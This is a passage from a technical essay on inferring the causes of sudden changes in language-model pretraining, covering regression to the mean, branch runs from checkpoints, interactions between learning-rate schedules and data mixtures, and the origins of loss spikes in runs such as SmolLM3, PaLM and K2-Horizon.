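The timing of the two changes may contain more information than the team used. Marin puts the hardware move at around 2.7 trillion tokens and the larger batch at around 2.77 trillion. If both figures are exact, about 17,000 steps separated the changes, and the training loss could show which one the spike followed. If the first figure is rounded, the two changes may have happened together. Marin wrote this account after the run, and a log written on the day would be more reliable. The account gives the batch increase as 50% in one place and threefold in another, though the batch sizes, about 4 and 12 million tokens, support the threefold figure.

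Teams can avoid bundling events by staggering them, and the earlier formula for the precision of a break date gives a rough minimum spacing. A team can date a jump twice the size of the noise to within about 3 checkpoints either way, so it needs at least 6 checkpoints between alterations. For a jump the same size as the noise, it would need 22. The spacing can be much shorter for a spike in the training loss, because the loss has a value at every step.

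Some changes belong together. Marin raised the learning rate by roughly the square root of three because it had tripled the batch size, so it makes sense to treat those two as one change. The position settings could probably have waited a few thousand steps. But staggering changes delays useful corrections, and it can't fully separate their effects if the first change acts slowly.

### Acting on the scores

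*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The team monitored benchmark scores during training and changed the learning rate or data mixture when scores stopped improving. The 8-billion-parameter model plateaued before 1.8 trillion tokens, so the team added a small amount of instruction-style data, and scores rose. After another plateau at 2.5 trillion tokens, the team lowered the learning rate, and scores rose again. The team lowered the rate once more at 3.2 trillion tokens. Godey and colleagues credit these changes with overcoming the plateaus.

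Low scores tend to recover even without intervention, an effect called regression to the mean. A measured score is the model's underlying level plus noise. If a team acts because the score is low, the noise at that moment is probably negative. It is unlikely to be as negative next time, so the score will probably rise whatever the team does.

*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) reports costs for three groups of patients with chronic illnesses. The most expensive fifth of each group cost an average of $20,000 to $27,000 in one year and $7,000 to $10,000 in the next. No programme to manage their illnesses was running at the time. If one had been, evaluators could have credited it with the whole fall.

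For normally distributed noise, the expected rebound is

C · σ · (1 − ρ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, ρ is the correlation between the first measurement and the next, and C is how far below average the selected measurements are, in standard deviations. If a team acts whenever a score is at least one standard deviation below its trend, C is about 1.5. With noise of 1 point and independent checkpoints, the next score will be 1.5 points closer to the trend on average, even if the alteration does nothing. With a correlation of 0.5, the rebound is about 0.8 points.

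A plateau can be an illusion of the same kind. Suppose a score improves steadily by 0.2 points per checkpoint, again with independent noise of 1 point, and the team compares the latest score with the one from five checkpoints earlier. The model has improved by 1 point, but the comparison will show no gain about 24% of the time. In those cases, the score will have fallen by an average of 0.8 points, and it will rise by an average of 1.9 over the next five checkpoints. An adjustment to training at that point would seem to have turned a decline into rapid improvement, even though the model improved at the same rate throughout.

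Checkpoint noise probably doesn't explain everything that happened in the Gaperon runs. The team used averages over several benchmarks, which are less noisy than single scores, and continued some phases for hundreds of billions of tokens. A lower learning rate often improves scores anyway. And not every alteration appeared to work, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved very little over its last 1.5 trillion tokens despite several more alterations. But even a real gain from lowering the learning rate doesn't show that the old rate had caused the plateau, because the same cut might have helped just as much at another time.

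Economists know this problem from job-training programmes. People's earnings often fall shortly before they enrol, a pattern called Ashenfelter's dip. *Labour by Design* (2022) explains that part of the rise after training may be a return to their normal earnings. Comparing participants with other workers doesn't solve the problem, because the two groups' earnings would have changed differently even without the training (a violation of parallel trends). The participants' recovery therefore makes the training look more effective than it was. *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* (2026) shows that controlling for earnings just before enrolment can still fail to correct this when enrolment also depends on lasting differences between people.

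The best remedy is to choose when to intervene without looking at the scores, either by fixing the step before the run or by drawing it at random. For example, a team might list 20 possible steps in advance and pick one at random. Afterwards it can estimate the effect at each of the 20 steps, and if the estimate at the real step is the largest, the p-value is 5%. *Power of a randomization test*, which covers this design for studies of individual patients, warns that the test is valid only if every step in the range was equally likely to be chosen.

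If there are several runs, the team can randomly choose a separate date for intervening in each. *A multiple baseline trial of adapted prolonged exposure psychotherapy* randomly assigns patients to wait two, three or four weeks for treatment, so that the severity of their symptoms can't determine when it starts. Randomising the date needs no extra training, but it may mean delaying a change that a run seems to need.

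A team that must react to scores should at least average several checkpoints first, as Linden recommends for medical measurements. Averaging five independent checkpoints reduces the noise from 1 point to 0.45. If the team acts when the result is at least one standard deviation below trend, averaging also reduces the expected rebound from 1.5 points to 0.7. Choosing less noisy benchmarks also helps. Heineman and colleagues found that a benchmark's noise over the last checkpoints closely tracked its noise over the whole run (R² of 0.95), so an earlier run can indicate which benchmarks are likely to produce false plateaus.

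### Dating an event by its first symptom

When no record exists of when an event happened, investigators sometimes infer the date from the outcome. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) show that this can be badly misleading in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, which examines a study by Kusumegi and colleagues of whether researchers post more papers after they start using language models. That study dated each researcher's adoption to the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts as written with a model's help.

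If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance of at least one flag in a month with n papers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each paper independently has a 10% chance of being flagged (p = 0.1), a month with one paper has a 10% chance of containing a flagged paper, and a month with five has a 41% chance. The supposed adoption date, which is the month of the first flagged paper, therefore tends to fall in a productive month. The months before it contain no flagged papers by definition, so they tend to be less productive than usual. Later months have no such restriction.

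Suppose a researcher averages two papers a month, the number varies randomly, and p is 0.2. Renault and colleagues' formulas give an expected 1.6 papers in the month before the first flag, 2.8 in the month of the flag and 2.0 in each month afterwards. An event study would show a surge followed by a lasting rise of 25%, even though the researcher's habits never changed. A perfect detector wouldn't remove the bias, because the bias comes from using the first detection as the date.

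Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 researchers whose output didn't respond to adopting language models, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. A test at the 5% level found a positive effect in 99.8% of runs when they dated adoption by first detection, and in 4.9% when they chose the date at random. They then repeated the original analysis on real papers. Output appeared to rise by about 43% when they used the detector, and by about 45% when they instead flagged any abstract that contained "data", "paper" or "find". They claim only that this method can't show an effect of language models on output, not that there is none.

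The equivalent in training is to date a fault to its first visible symptom. Suppose a healthy model's scores vary around a constant level with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the team dates the start of a fault to the first checkpoint more than 1.5 points below that level. About one checkpoint in 15 falls that low by chance. The checkpoints before the alarm average 0.14 points above the true level, because none of them fell below the threshold. The alarm checkpoint averages 1.9 points below the true level, and later checkpoints average the true level again. Comparing scores before and after the alarm would therefore show a sudden drop of about 2 points and a small lasting loss, even though the model has no fault.

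A fault may cause symptoms long after it is introduced. After the first decay phase of its 8-billion-parameter run, Marin lowered the learning rate further on a side branch, and the training loss began to rise slowly. The team tried resetting the optimizer state and removing weight decay, the term that shrinks the parameters, but neither helped. It then reran the branch while tracking the size of the parameters and found that the output layer was growing uncontrollably. Adding a small penalty on large output values, known as z-loss, stopped the rise. The run had lacked this penalty from the start, so Marin could not have found the omission by looking for a change made around the time the loss began to rise. The low learning rate may still have been necessary for the problem to appear.

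Dating a fault too late also distorts estimates of the damage. If the fault began 20 checkpoints before anyone noticed it, the scores used as a healthy baseline already include some of the harm, and the estimated effect will usually be too small. Scores that are low by chance push the estimate the other way, so an investigator can't assume the estimate is off in a particular direction.

It is much better to date the event from a record that doesn't depend on the scores, such as the code history, the saved settings or the creation time of a cached data file. Without such a record, the team can look in saved checkpoints for a direct trace of the fault, such as a growing output layer. If the team has to date the event from a symptom, it should apply the same dating rule to a run without the fault and see how large an apparent effect the rule produces there.

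### When a plausible explanation is enough

Engineers often can't wait for a proper test. Godey and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on 256 processors, so leaving them idle for a day would have wasted about 6,100 processor-hours. The team had access to the computer for three months and could not restart a failed run.

Engineers have evidence besides timing. They know which components an alteration affects, what similar faults looked like in other runs, and which explanations are physically impossible. This knowledge may make an attribution quite reasonable even when the statistical evidence for it looks weak.

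A repair can be worth trying even if the diagnosis behind it is probably wrong. A repair that takes one day of training and would save ten days if the diagnosis is correct breaks even at a 10% chance of success. That chance is far too low to treat the diagnosis as established.

In Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, for example, the loss failed to recover fully from one spike, and the team wrote only "I dunno why" in its notes on the reason. The team added QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors that attention heads compare and so limits how extreme the attention scores can become. Other developers had reported that it made large models more stable. Marin kept the existing parameters and optimizer state and was prepared to discard the new run if it failed, but the spikes disappeared.

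The earlier repairs had sounded plausible too. Unusually large updates always came before the loss spikes, so the team tried limiting them, but this made little difference. A team that keeps trying repairs until a run recovers will always have one that came just before the recovery, whether or not it helped. The case for QK-Norm is stronger because its mechanism and other developers' experience also support it, but its success still doesn't show what set off the spikes.

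An informal explanation becomes more dangerous when a team relies on it for the next run. Marin left QK-Norm out of its 32-billion-parameter model partly because its 8-billion-parameter run and a 70-billion-parameter trial had been stable without it. Marin later attributed that decision to "some hubris".

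## Separating causes by training again with one thing changed

Timing and a plausible mechanism don't show what the run would have done without the alteration. A team can find out by returning to a checkpoint from just before the alteration and training from it twice, once with the alteration and once without. This branch run is the closest practical version of Lewis's comparison, because both copies share the same training history up to that checkpoint.

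### Setting up a branch

The team picks a checkpoint from shortly before the suspected event and restores the parameters, the optimizer state and the position in the data.

Restarting from a checkpoint without the optimizer state can make the loss jump even if the team changes nothing else. AdamW moves each parameter by the learning rate times m/√v, where m is a running average of the gradients and v is a running average of their squares. When gradients are mostly noise, they largely cancel in m, and with Bilibili's settings a typical parameter moves by about 0.23 of the learning rate at each step. At the first step after a reset, the averages contain a single gradient, so with the usual start-up correction every parameter moves by the full learning rate, more than four times as far.

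The data position matters because a branch that restarts from the beginning of the data trains on text the model has already seen. Its loss may look better for that reason alone.

The unaltered branch also tests whether the restart reproduces the original run. If its loss matches the original run's logged loss at each step, the original run can serve as the control and the team only has to run the altered branch. If the losses differ, something changed at the restart, such as the software version, and the team should compare the two branches with each other and ignore the original run.

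*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 branch runs that continued training on web text and mathematics. Every branch began with a fresh optimizer and no warm-up. Comparisons between the branches are fair because they all had the same reset, but none shows exactly how the original run would have continued.

When the change is to the data, the two branches can't train on identical batches. The paper reduced the resulting noise by calculating how many mathematics sequences each batch should contain, instead of drawing them at random.

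The team should then repeat the pair with different data orders, keeping the order the same within each pair as far as possible so that an odd stretch of documents affects both branches. These repeats show whether the alteration reliably changes this particular model, but not whether it would change a similar model trained from scratch with another seed, because all the branches start from the same parameters.

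### Two alterations at once

A team that lowered the learning rate and changed the data mixture at the same step can separate the effects of the two changes by training four branches. Y is the final score of each branch.

| | Old mixture | New mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Old learning rate | Y₀₀ | Y₀₁ |
| Lower learning rate | Y₁₀ | Y₁₁ |

The effects are then

learning rate alone = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀

mixture alone = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀

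interaction = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

The interaction is how much the effect of one alteration changes when the other is also present. An event study can at best estimate Y₁₁ − Y₀₀, which is the sum of the two separate effects and the interaction. If the interaction is close to zero, the team can reasonably say how much of a jump came from each alteration. If it is large, part of the jump came from the combination, and there is no single correct way to divide that part between the two alterations.

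The interaction can be larger than either effect. In one of the experiments in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, a model with 3 billion parameters had trained on 40 billion tokens of web text. Each branch then trained on another 4 billion tokens, a quarter of them mathematics. The learning rate either stayed constant or fell steadily, and the mathematics was either spread evenly or saved for the end. These are the final losses on held-out mathematics text:

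| | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics spread evenly | 1.637 | 1.635 |
| Mathematics all at the end | 1.618 | 1.734 |

Saving the mathematics for the end lowered the loss by 0.019 when the learning rate was constant, but raised it by 0.099 when the rate was falling. The interaction, which is the difference between these two effects, is 0.118. Whether the change in data order helped therefore depends on the learning rate schedule.

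Three repeats of a related branch, on different training text, gave losses between 1.649 and 1.653. The interaction is far larger than this 0.004 range, but the difference of 0.002 in the top row is smaller, so the two branches in that row give no good evidence that the falling rate helped.

Measuring an interaction between two factors takes four times as many runs as measuring the average effect of one factor to the same precision. If each of the four cells has k independent runs with a standard deviation of s, the standard error is 2s/√k for the interaction and s/√k for the effect of one factor averaged over both settings of the other.

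### What a lower learning rate does

A lower learning rate can improve the loss suddenly because it calms the parameters down. Suppose the loss depends on one parameter θ as ½hθ², where h is the curvature, and each gradient contains random noise with variance σ². In plain gradient descent, the slope pulls θ towards zero and the noise keeps knocking it away. With a small learning rate η, the variance of θ settles at about ησ²/(2h), which adds about

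ησ²/4

to the average loss. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore removes about nine tenths of this extra loss. In steep directions the loss falls within a few steps, while progress along shallow directions becomes slower. Much of the sudden improvement is progress that the noise had been hiding.

According to *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), AdamW reduces noise in a similar way. Its weight decay shrinks old updates a little at every step, so the parameters are a weighted average of past updates. The average extends over roughly 1/(learning rate × weight decay) steps, which is 20,000 at Bilibili's peak learning rate of 0.0005 and weight decay of 0.1. Halving the learning rate doubles that number, so more of the noise cancels out.

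Lowering the learning rate all the way to zero can help a lot. Bergsma and colleagues did this with a 610-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter, and it reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with the rate lowered only to a tenth of its peak.

A sudden drop in loss at the start of the decay phase can occur without producing a better final model. Li and colleagues compared three schedules on a small model. Only the one with a long constant phase produced the drop, but all three runs finished with almost the same loss. The schedule therefore affected the timing of the improvement much more than its final size.

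The learning rate in the log is also only part of what determines the size of a step. Moving a parameter by 0.001 matters more if its value is 0.01 than if it is 1. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, therefore divide the learning rate by the norm of each parameter matrix W, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

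effective learning rate = η / ‖W‖

They trained models with very different learning-rate schedules, but rescaled the matrices at every step so that this ratio followed the same path in each run. The loss curves almost coincided, with an average gap that was always below 0.005 in 26 comparisons of models with 100 million to a billion parameters. In one of these setups, changing only the seed for the initial parameters produced an average gap of 0.011, and changing only the data order produced a gap of 0.016. The gaps below 0.005 were measurable because the paired runs shared their initial parameters and data order.

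An investigator can therefore also check the norms. If they grow by 25% while the logged learning rate stays the same, the effective rate falls by 20%. A change that seems unrelated to the learning rate can also act through the effective rate. When Liu and colleagues turned off weight decay, the norms grew, the effective rate fell faster and the loss left its old path. They then kept weight decay off and adjusted only the learning rate to restore the effective rate, and the loss stayed within 0.005 of the old path on average. A branch run that changes the weight decay may therefore be a test of the effective learning rate, and the team can tell only if it has recorded the norms.

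The rule is approximate. The gap increased to 0.018 in models without QK-Norm whose other normalization layers had fixed scaling factors, and it also increased when the learning rate and norms changed quickly. Liu and colleagues limit their claim to the loss and note that two runs with the same loss curve could still differ in their abilities.

### What a new data mixture does

Changing the mixture changes what the model is trained to do well. If a source makes up a share r of the tokens, training reduces

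r × (loss on that source) + (1 − r) × (loss on everything else)

When mathematics is raised from 3% to 6% of the training mix, the held-out mathematics loss usually starts to improve soon afterwards. The improvement need not be proportional to the change. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that a model can learn almost nothing from a small share of factual text but a lot from a slightly larger share.

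One experiment mixed web text with invented biographies of 320,000 people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of these facts when the biographies made up 25% of the data or less. Above about 30%, recall rose steadily. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, recall was close to zero at 30% and reached 80% at 40%. Training for longer barely helped below the threshold, even when the model had seen each biography hundreds of times.

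Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. Suppose one more unit of capacity would reduce the loss by v on the biographies or by w on web text. Storing biographies is then worthwhile only if

r × v > (1 − r) × w

or, rearranged, if r is greater than w/(v + w). If w is half of v, the threshold is one third. A larger model has already learned the more useful patterns in web text, so w is smaller and the threshold is lower.

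These thresholds came from separate runs with different fixed mixtures, so they don't directly show that changing the mixture during a run causes a jump. They do make such a jump plausible, and they explain how an increase from 10% to 20% could do nothing while a later increase from 20% to 40% has a dramatic effect. Random facts about invented people are an extreme case, since the model can't work them out from anything else it knows. But Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and in a task where small models learned to calculate the slope of a line.

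Gu and colleagues found similar results with different peak learning rates and two different schedules, whereas the mathematics experiment showed a large interaction. The timing of the data probably explains the difference. Gu and colleagues kept the share of biographies constant, so the model saw them at every learning rate. In the mathematics experiment, the falling rate averaged about 14% of its peak over the final quarter of training, so mathematics saved for the end produced much smaller updates than mathematics spread evenly, for which the average rate was 51% of the peak. A constant rate removes this disadvantage, and saving the mathematics for the end leaves no later web text to weaken what the model has learned.

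Other work has found similar interactions. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* identifies learning rate decay as one reason why ordering text from worst to best has helped so little. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that models tolerate fewer repetitions of the same text if decay starts earlier. If held-out loss begins to rise soon after decay starts, an investigator should therefore check how often the data has been repeated.

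These are reasons not to lower the learning rate and change the data mixture at the same step, as is common practice. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* reports 19 tests of when to start lowering the rate. In all of them, the best result came from keeping the rate high for most of the training after mathematics was added. In one test, a model with 630 million parameters finished with a mathematics loss of 1.539 when the rate started to fall as mathematics was added, and 1.516 when it fell only during the last 40% of the training with mathematics. Making the two changes at different times improved the model here, and would also have made their effects easier to distinguish.

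### Bilibili's comparisons

Li and colleagues compared four training runs to see whether a lower learning rate and better data work well together. Two of the runs used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout training. The other two kept the rate constant until the final 10% of training, then lowered it. In each pair, one run received more curated text, such as books and academic papers, over the final 10%.

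The late decay with curated text gave the best average score, 38.10. Adding curated text raised the score under the late decay but slightly lowered it under the cosine schedule, so the data and the schedule interacted. Li and colleagues suspect that the model needs time to adjust to the new text and that the cosine schedule makes the learning rate too low for this. If both schedules ended at a tenth of the peak, the learning rate over the final 10% of training would have averaged about 11% of its peak under the cosine schedule and 55% under a linear decay, which supports this explanation.

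The experiment compares two ways of lowering the learning rate, but it can't isolate the effect of lowering it, because no run kept the rate constant to the end. The runs also didn't branch from one checkpoint. The cosine models had already spent a long time at low learning rates when the curated text was introduced, so they differed from the other models before the data changed. Each condition had only one run, so the slightly lower score under cosine could also be noise.

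Bilibili's other comparison is a proper branch run. The team trained two copies of one checkpoint from the constant phase for 50,000 steps, with the same falling learning rate. Both copies received natural text with a larger share of curated material, but one also had 7% instruction data (examples of requests and answers) added to its mixture.

| Test | Natural text | With instruction data | Difference |
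|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 | +7.5 |
| C-Eval | 43.61 | 52.41 | +8.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.75 | 59.57 | +16.8 |
| GSM8K | 12.81 | 28.89 | +16.1 |
| HumanEval | 12.20 | 18.29 | +6.1 |
| HellaSwag | 63.21 | 57.80 | −5.4 |

This is strong evidence that the instruction data raised the MMLU score. Both branches had the same earlier training, schedule and length, and a gap of 7.5 points is large compared with ordinary noise on that exam. It is less clear whether the model learned facts and reasoning or mainly how to answer exam questions.

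The HellaSwag scores suggest that format had a large effect. In the branches, instruction data lowered the score by 5 points. But in Bilibili's released models, which had a longer decay phase, the version with instruction data scored 80.69 and the version without it scored 62.63. For HellaSwag and ARC, Li and colleagues computed one score from the probability of the full answer and another from the probability of its letter, then reported the higher. Under this rule, a model that learns to answer by letter could score much higher without learning anything else. Publishing both scores for each branch would show whether that happened.

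The comparison also doesn't explain the rest of the improvement, since scores rose sharply in both branches once the decay phase began. A checkpoint that Bilibili released from before that phase scores 35.3 on MMLU, so the natural-text branch gained about 8 points if it started from a similar level. During the phase, the learning rate fell and the share of curated text rose. Three more branches from the same checkpoint would separate those effects: one with neither change, one with only the lower learning rate and one with only the curated text. These branches would not explain the earlier jump in Bilibili's scores, which came before the learning rate or the mixture had changed.

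### How Hugging Face found the seed fault

A branch run can't reveal a fault that only affected training before the checkpoint. In SmolLM3, two processors shared a seed, which affected the model's initial parameters, so correcting the code and continuing from a later checkpoint would have changed nothing. Hugging Face had to compare runs from their first step.

After two days of training, the only sign of a problem was that SmolLM3 lagged behind SmolLM2, even though it had 3 billion parameters to SmolLM2's 1.7 billion and a better data mixture. Its loss was still falling and its scores were still rising, but more slowly than the team expected.

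A model that learns inefficiently from the start can still have a smooth loss curve, which looks healthy unless there is a better curve to compare it with. SmolLM2's loss would have been a poor comparison because the two models used different tokenizers, which split text differently and so change the loss per token. The team noticed the problem only because it had kept exam scores from SmolLM2's intermediate checkpoints.

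The team had already tested each change to the architecture and the data in shorter runs, so it then looked for differences between the two projects that it had not tested. The most obvious was tensor parallelism, which splits the large matrices inside a model across several processors. SmolLM3 needed two processors, while SmolLM2 fitted on one. The shorter runs with 3 billion parameters had also used tensor parallelism, and their results had made sense. But the fault would have been present in all of them, so comparing them with each other could not reveal it.

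To test the suspicion, the team trained two copies of a model small enough to fit on one processor, one with tensor parallelism and one without. The model had 1.7 billion parameters and otherwise used SmolLM3's architecture, data and settings. The copy with tensor parallelism had a consistently higher loss and lower exam scores.

This showed that something in the team's version of tensor parallelism was harmful, but not which part. The team compared the parameters of the two copies and found the shared seed. They fixed this by adding the processor's number to the seed. When they repeated the paired runs with this change, the losses and exam scores matched.

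The second pair makes the diagnosis convincing. Tensor parallelism also changes how processors exchange and combine numbers, which could have caused the original gap. But changing only the seeds closed the gap, so the other differences can't have mattered much. As a final check, the team trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one with SmolLM2's recipe and one with SmolLM3's. Both did better than the old 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the one with SmolLM3's recipe did best.

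The team found and corrected the fault within a day of noticing the gap. It then restarted the main run from the beginning, discarding about a trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens of training.

### Cost, scale and choice of checkpoint

Branch runs use less compute than full runs, but the total adds up quickly. When Hugging Face tested new datasets for the later stages of SmolLM3, it trained for 50 billion tokens at a time from a checkpoint at about 7 trillion tokens. Each test used less than half a percent of the tokens in the full run. A two-by-two design with three data orders takes twelve runs of that length, or more than 5% of the full run's tokens.

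Short branches can also misrepresent lasting effects. Liu and colleagues found that a model with weight decay had a higher loss than one without it for much of training, but a lower loss near the end. Stopping the comparison early would have made the worse setting look better. In the experiments on mathematics data, lowering the learning rate from the moment the mathematics began raised the 3-billion-parameter model's final loss by 0.031 in branches of 4 billion tokens and by 0.012 in branches of 10 billion.

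Many teams save money by testing a smaller model instead. This worked for the seed fault because correlated initial parameters harm small and large models alike. It is much riskier for changes to the data. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a small model could learn almost nothing from the same share of biographies that taught a larger one most of the facts. A team that tested only the small model would have concluded that the data was useless. Even the direction of an effect can differ between models. Compared with a constant rate, starting the decay together with the mathematics improved the final loss of the 630-million-parameter model but worsened that of the 3-billion-parameter model, which also had a different architecture and much shorter training.

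Comparing one altered branch with one unaltered branch is often not enough when a model either acquires a skill or doesn't. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the Pythia models acquire some abilities at random, varying between seeds and between training steps. Suppose an alteration has no effect and each branch independently has a 50% chance of acquiring the skill. In a quarter of single comparisons, the altered branch will have the skill and the unaltered one won't. With three altered and three unaltered branches, the chance that all the altered ones have the skill and none of the unaltered ones do is 1.6%.

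The starting checkpoint can also affect the result. The mathematics experiments branched from the original run after 20, 30 and 40 billion tokens. The interaction between learning rate and data order was 0.131, 0.119 and 0.118 respectively, so it hardly depended on the checkpoint. But with the mathematics spread evenly, the benefit of the falling learning rate shrank from 0.007 to 0.002, which could be a real decline or noise.

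*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) varied the timing more thoroughly, training ten models for each learning-rate schedule and inserting the same 5 billion tokens of high-quality data into a different tenth of training each time. Few teams have the compute to do this with a large model, but they could at least test whether a change has its effect only at a particular stage of training by making it at two checkpoints, one just before the suspected event and one well before it.

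## Whether loss spikes come from the data or from the state of the model

The cause of a loss spike is easier to test than the cause of most other sudden changes. The log records the exact step and batch, and a checkpoint from shortly before the spike is often available. An investigator can rerun the steps around the spike with different data, or train a different copy of the model on the same data.

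Loss spiked about 20 times while Google was training PaLM, a 2022 language model with 540 billion parameters. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training, the team went back each time to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. *ZClip* (2025), which proposes a way to limit large gradients, puts the amount skipped at several hundred batches. The run recovered, which suggests that the data contributed to the spikes. But *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the spikes did not come back when the PaLM team trained on the same batches from different checkpoints. The team suspected rare combinations of a particular batch and a particular optimizer state.

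### What each explanation predicts

A loss spike could come from a bad batch that would cause a spike in any similar model. It could also come from the state of the model (its parameters and optimizer state), which may have become so unstable that ordinary text triggers a spike. Or it could require both a bad batch and an unstable state.

| Test | Bad batch | Unstable state | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
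| Skip the batch | No spike | A spike soon afterwards, on other data | No spike there, but another batch may cause one later |
| Train on the batch from another checkpoint | Spike | No spike if that checkpoint is stable | Usually no spike |
| Use new initial parameters and the same data order | Spike at the same step | Spikes at other steps, or none | Spikes mostly at other steps |

PaLM's results fit the last column, but the skipping test is weaker than it looks because a restart might avoid a spike by luck. Computers that split a calculation across many processors don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding errors can make two runs from the same checkpoint drift apart. The missing control is to restart from that checkpoint with the same batches and see how often the spike returns.

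### Replays and discarded branches in K2-Horizon

The training of the 375-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* included this control by accident. Near step 199,555 of the first training phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from its checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again. Six restarts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there or within four steps. The engineers then restarted from step 196,000, and that replay passed the same point without a spike. So did four later restarts from step 199,500, presumably from the checkpoint the replay had saved.

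If every replay used the same batches, the data alone can't explain the spikes, because the same text caused no spike in a copy of the model that differed only by rounding errors accumulated over 3,500 steps. If the two versions of the checkpoint had been equally likely to spike, the chance of all five spikes falling among the first six of these eleven attempts would have been only about 1.3%.

The model's state alone may not have been enough to cause the five spikes. They began at almost the same step, so a particular batch could have triggered them, or the unstable checkpoint could have needed about 40 steps to fail on any text. Restarting the checkpoint on different text would have distinguished these explanations. The loss spiked again near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520, and the run restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 before returning to step 200,000 allowed it to continue.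 The loss spiked on several different batches within about 1,000 steps, which suggests that the model was unusually fragile during that period.

To count spikes consistently, the team used a measure from *K2-V2* (2025), the report on its previous model, which had 70 billion parameters:

z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The recent median covers a trailing window 1% as long as the run, and MAD is the median distance of the losses in that window from their running median. For normally distributed noise, multiplying MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. A few extreme losses hardly affect either median. In *K2-Horizon*, a spike starts when z rises above 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

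| Model | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks of more than 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375B, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

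In the first phase of training the largest model, 69% of the spikes happened on branches that the team discarded. The finished loss curve omits these spikes, so it makes the run look much calmer than it was. However, the total of 184 discarded spikes overstates the number of separate problems, because repeated failures at the same place are each counted.

Most of the spikes were harmless. Half of those in the first phase of the final run lasted four steps or fewer. But during one spike on a discarded branch, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 at around step 84,114 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. When the run resumed from step 82,001, it went through the same steps without a spike. In the earlier 70-billion-parameter run, the team rolled back only for wide spikes like this, because they had seen that such spikes sometimes lowered test scores.

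Two pairs of models provide another test, because the two models in each pair trained on identical batches at every step. The 3.7B and 36B models had the same peak learning rate, yet the final 3.7B run had 225 spikes and the final 36B run had 30. The 7B model had four times as many spikes as the 32B, but its learning rate was also twice as high. The threshold for a spike depends on each run's noise, so the counts aren't perfectly comparable, but differences this large are hard to explain by the data alone.

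The two models in a pair could still have spiked on some of the same batches. If their spikes were unrelated and spread evenly, on average fewer than one of the 32B model's 100 spikes would fall within ten steps of one of the 7B model's 403. Anyone could check this in the public training logs. Even ten matches would be good evidence that some batches tend to cause spikes in both models.

The timing of spikes also suggests that the learning rate plays a role. The 0.9B model's learning rate fell throughout training, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40% of the run. In the other models, which had a constant learning rate, the share was 43% to 67%. Bad batches alone would not explain this difference, because well-shuffled data would produce spikes at about the same rate throughout, whatever the schedule. The K2 team suspects that the long constant phase is responsible, though the 0.9B model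 also differed in size and batch size.

The team then checked whether the size of the gradient predicted spikes. In the largest model, it did so only in the ten steps before a spike. Each standard deviation by which the logarithm of the gradient's size exceeded its usual level was associated with 1.9 times the odds of a spike in the first phase and 1.8 times in the second. Gradients from 11 to 100 steps earlier added no measurable predictive power.

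A high gradient is a poor predictor of a spike even ten steps ahead. The first phase had 267 spikes in at least 210,000 steps, so a spike began on at most 0.13% of steps. When the gradient is two standard deviations above normal, the odds of a spike are 3.6 times higher but still less than one in 200. The K2 team also notes that a rise so close to the spike may be the start of the spike rather than a separate warning.

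### Data that causes spikes only sometimes

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of open models, gives the best evidence that both data and state matter. The developers looked at the batches on which an earlier model's loss had spiked and found many long, repetitive sequences. But the same sequence could cause a spike in a large model and not in a small one, or in one data order and not after reshuffling. It also appeared in batches that caused no spike.

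The developers then removed documents in which a passage of 1 to 13 tokens repeated at least 32 times, and added a filter that ignored any remaining ones when calculating the loss. In a comparison of runs with and without the filter, it eliminated many of the spikes in gradient size, but not all. It had no effect on a slow rise in gradient size over the run, which tended to accompany more frequent spikes. Repetitive text therefore triggered some of the spikes, but something else was making the model more prone to them.

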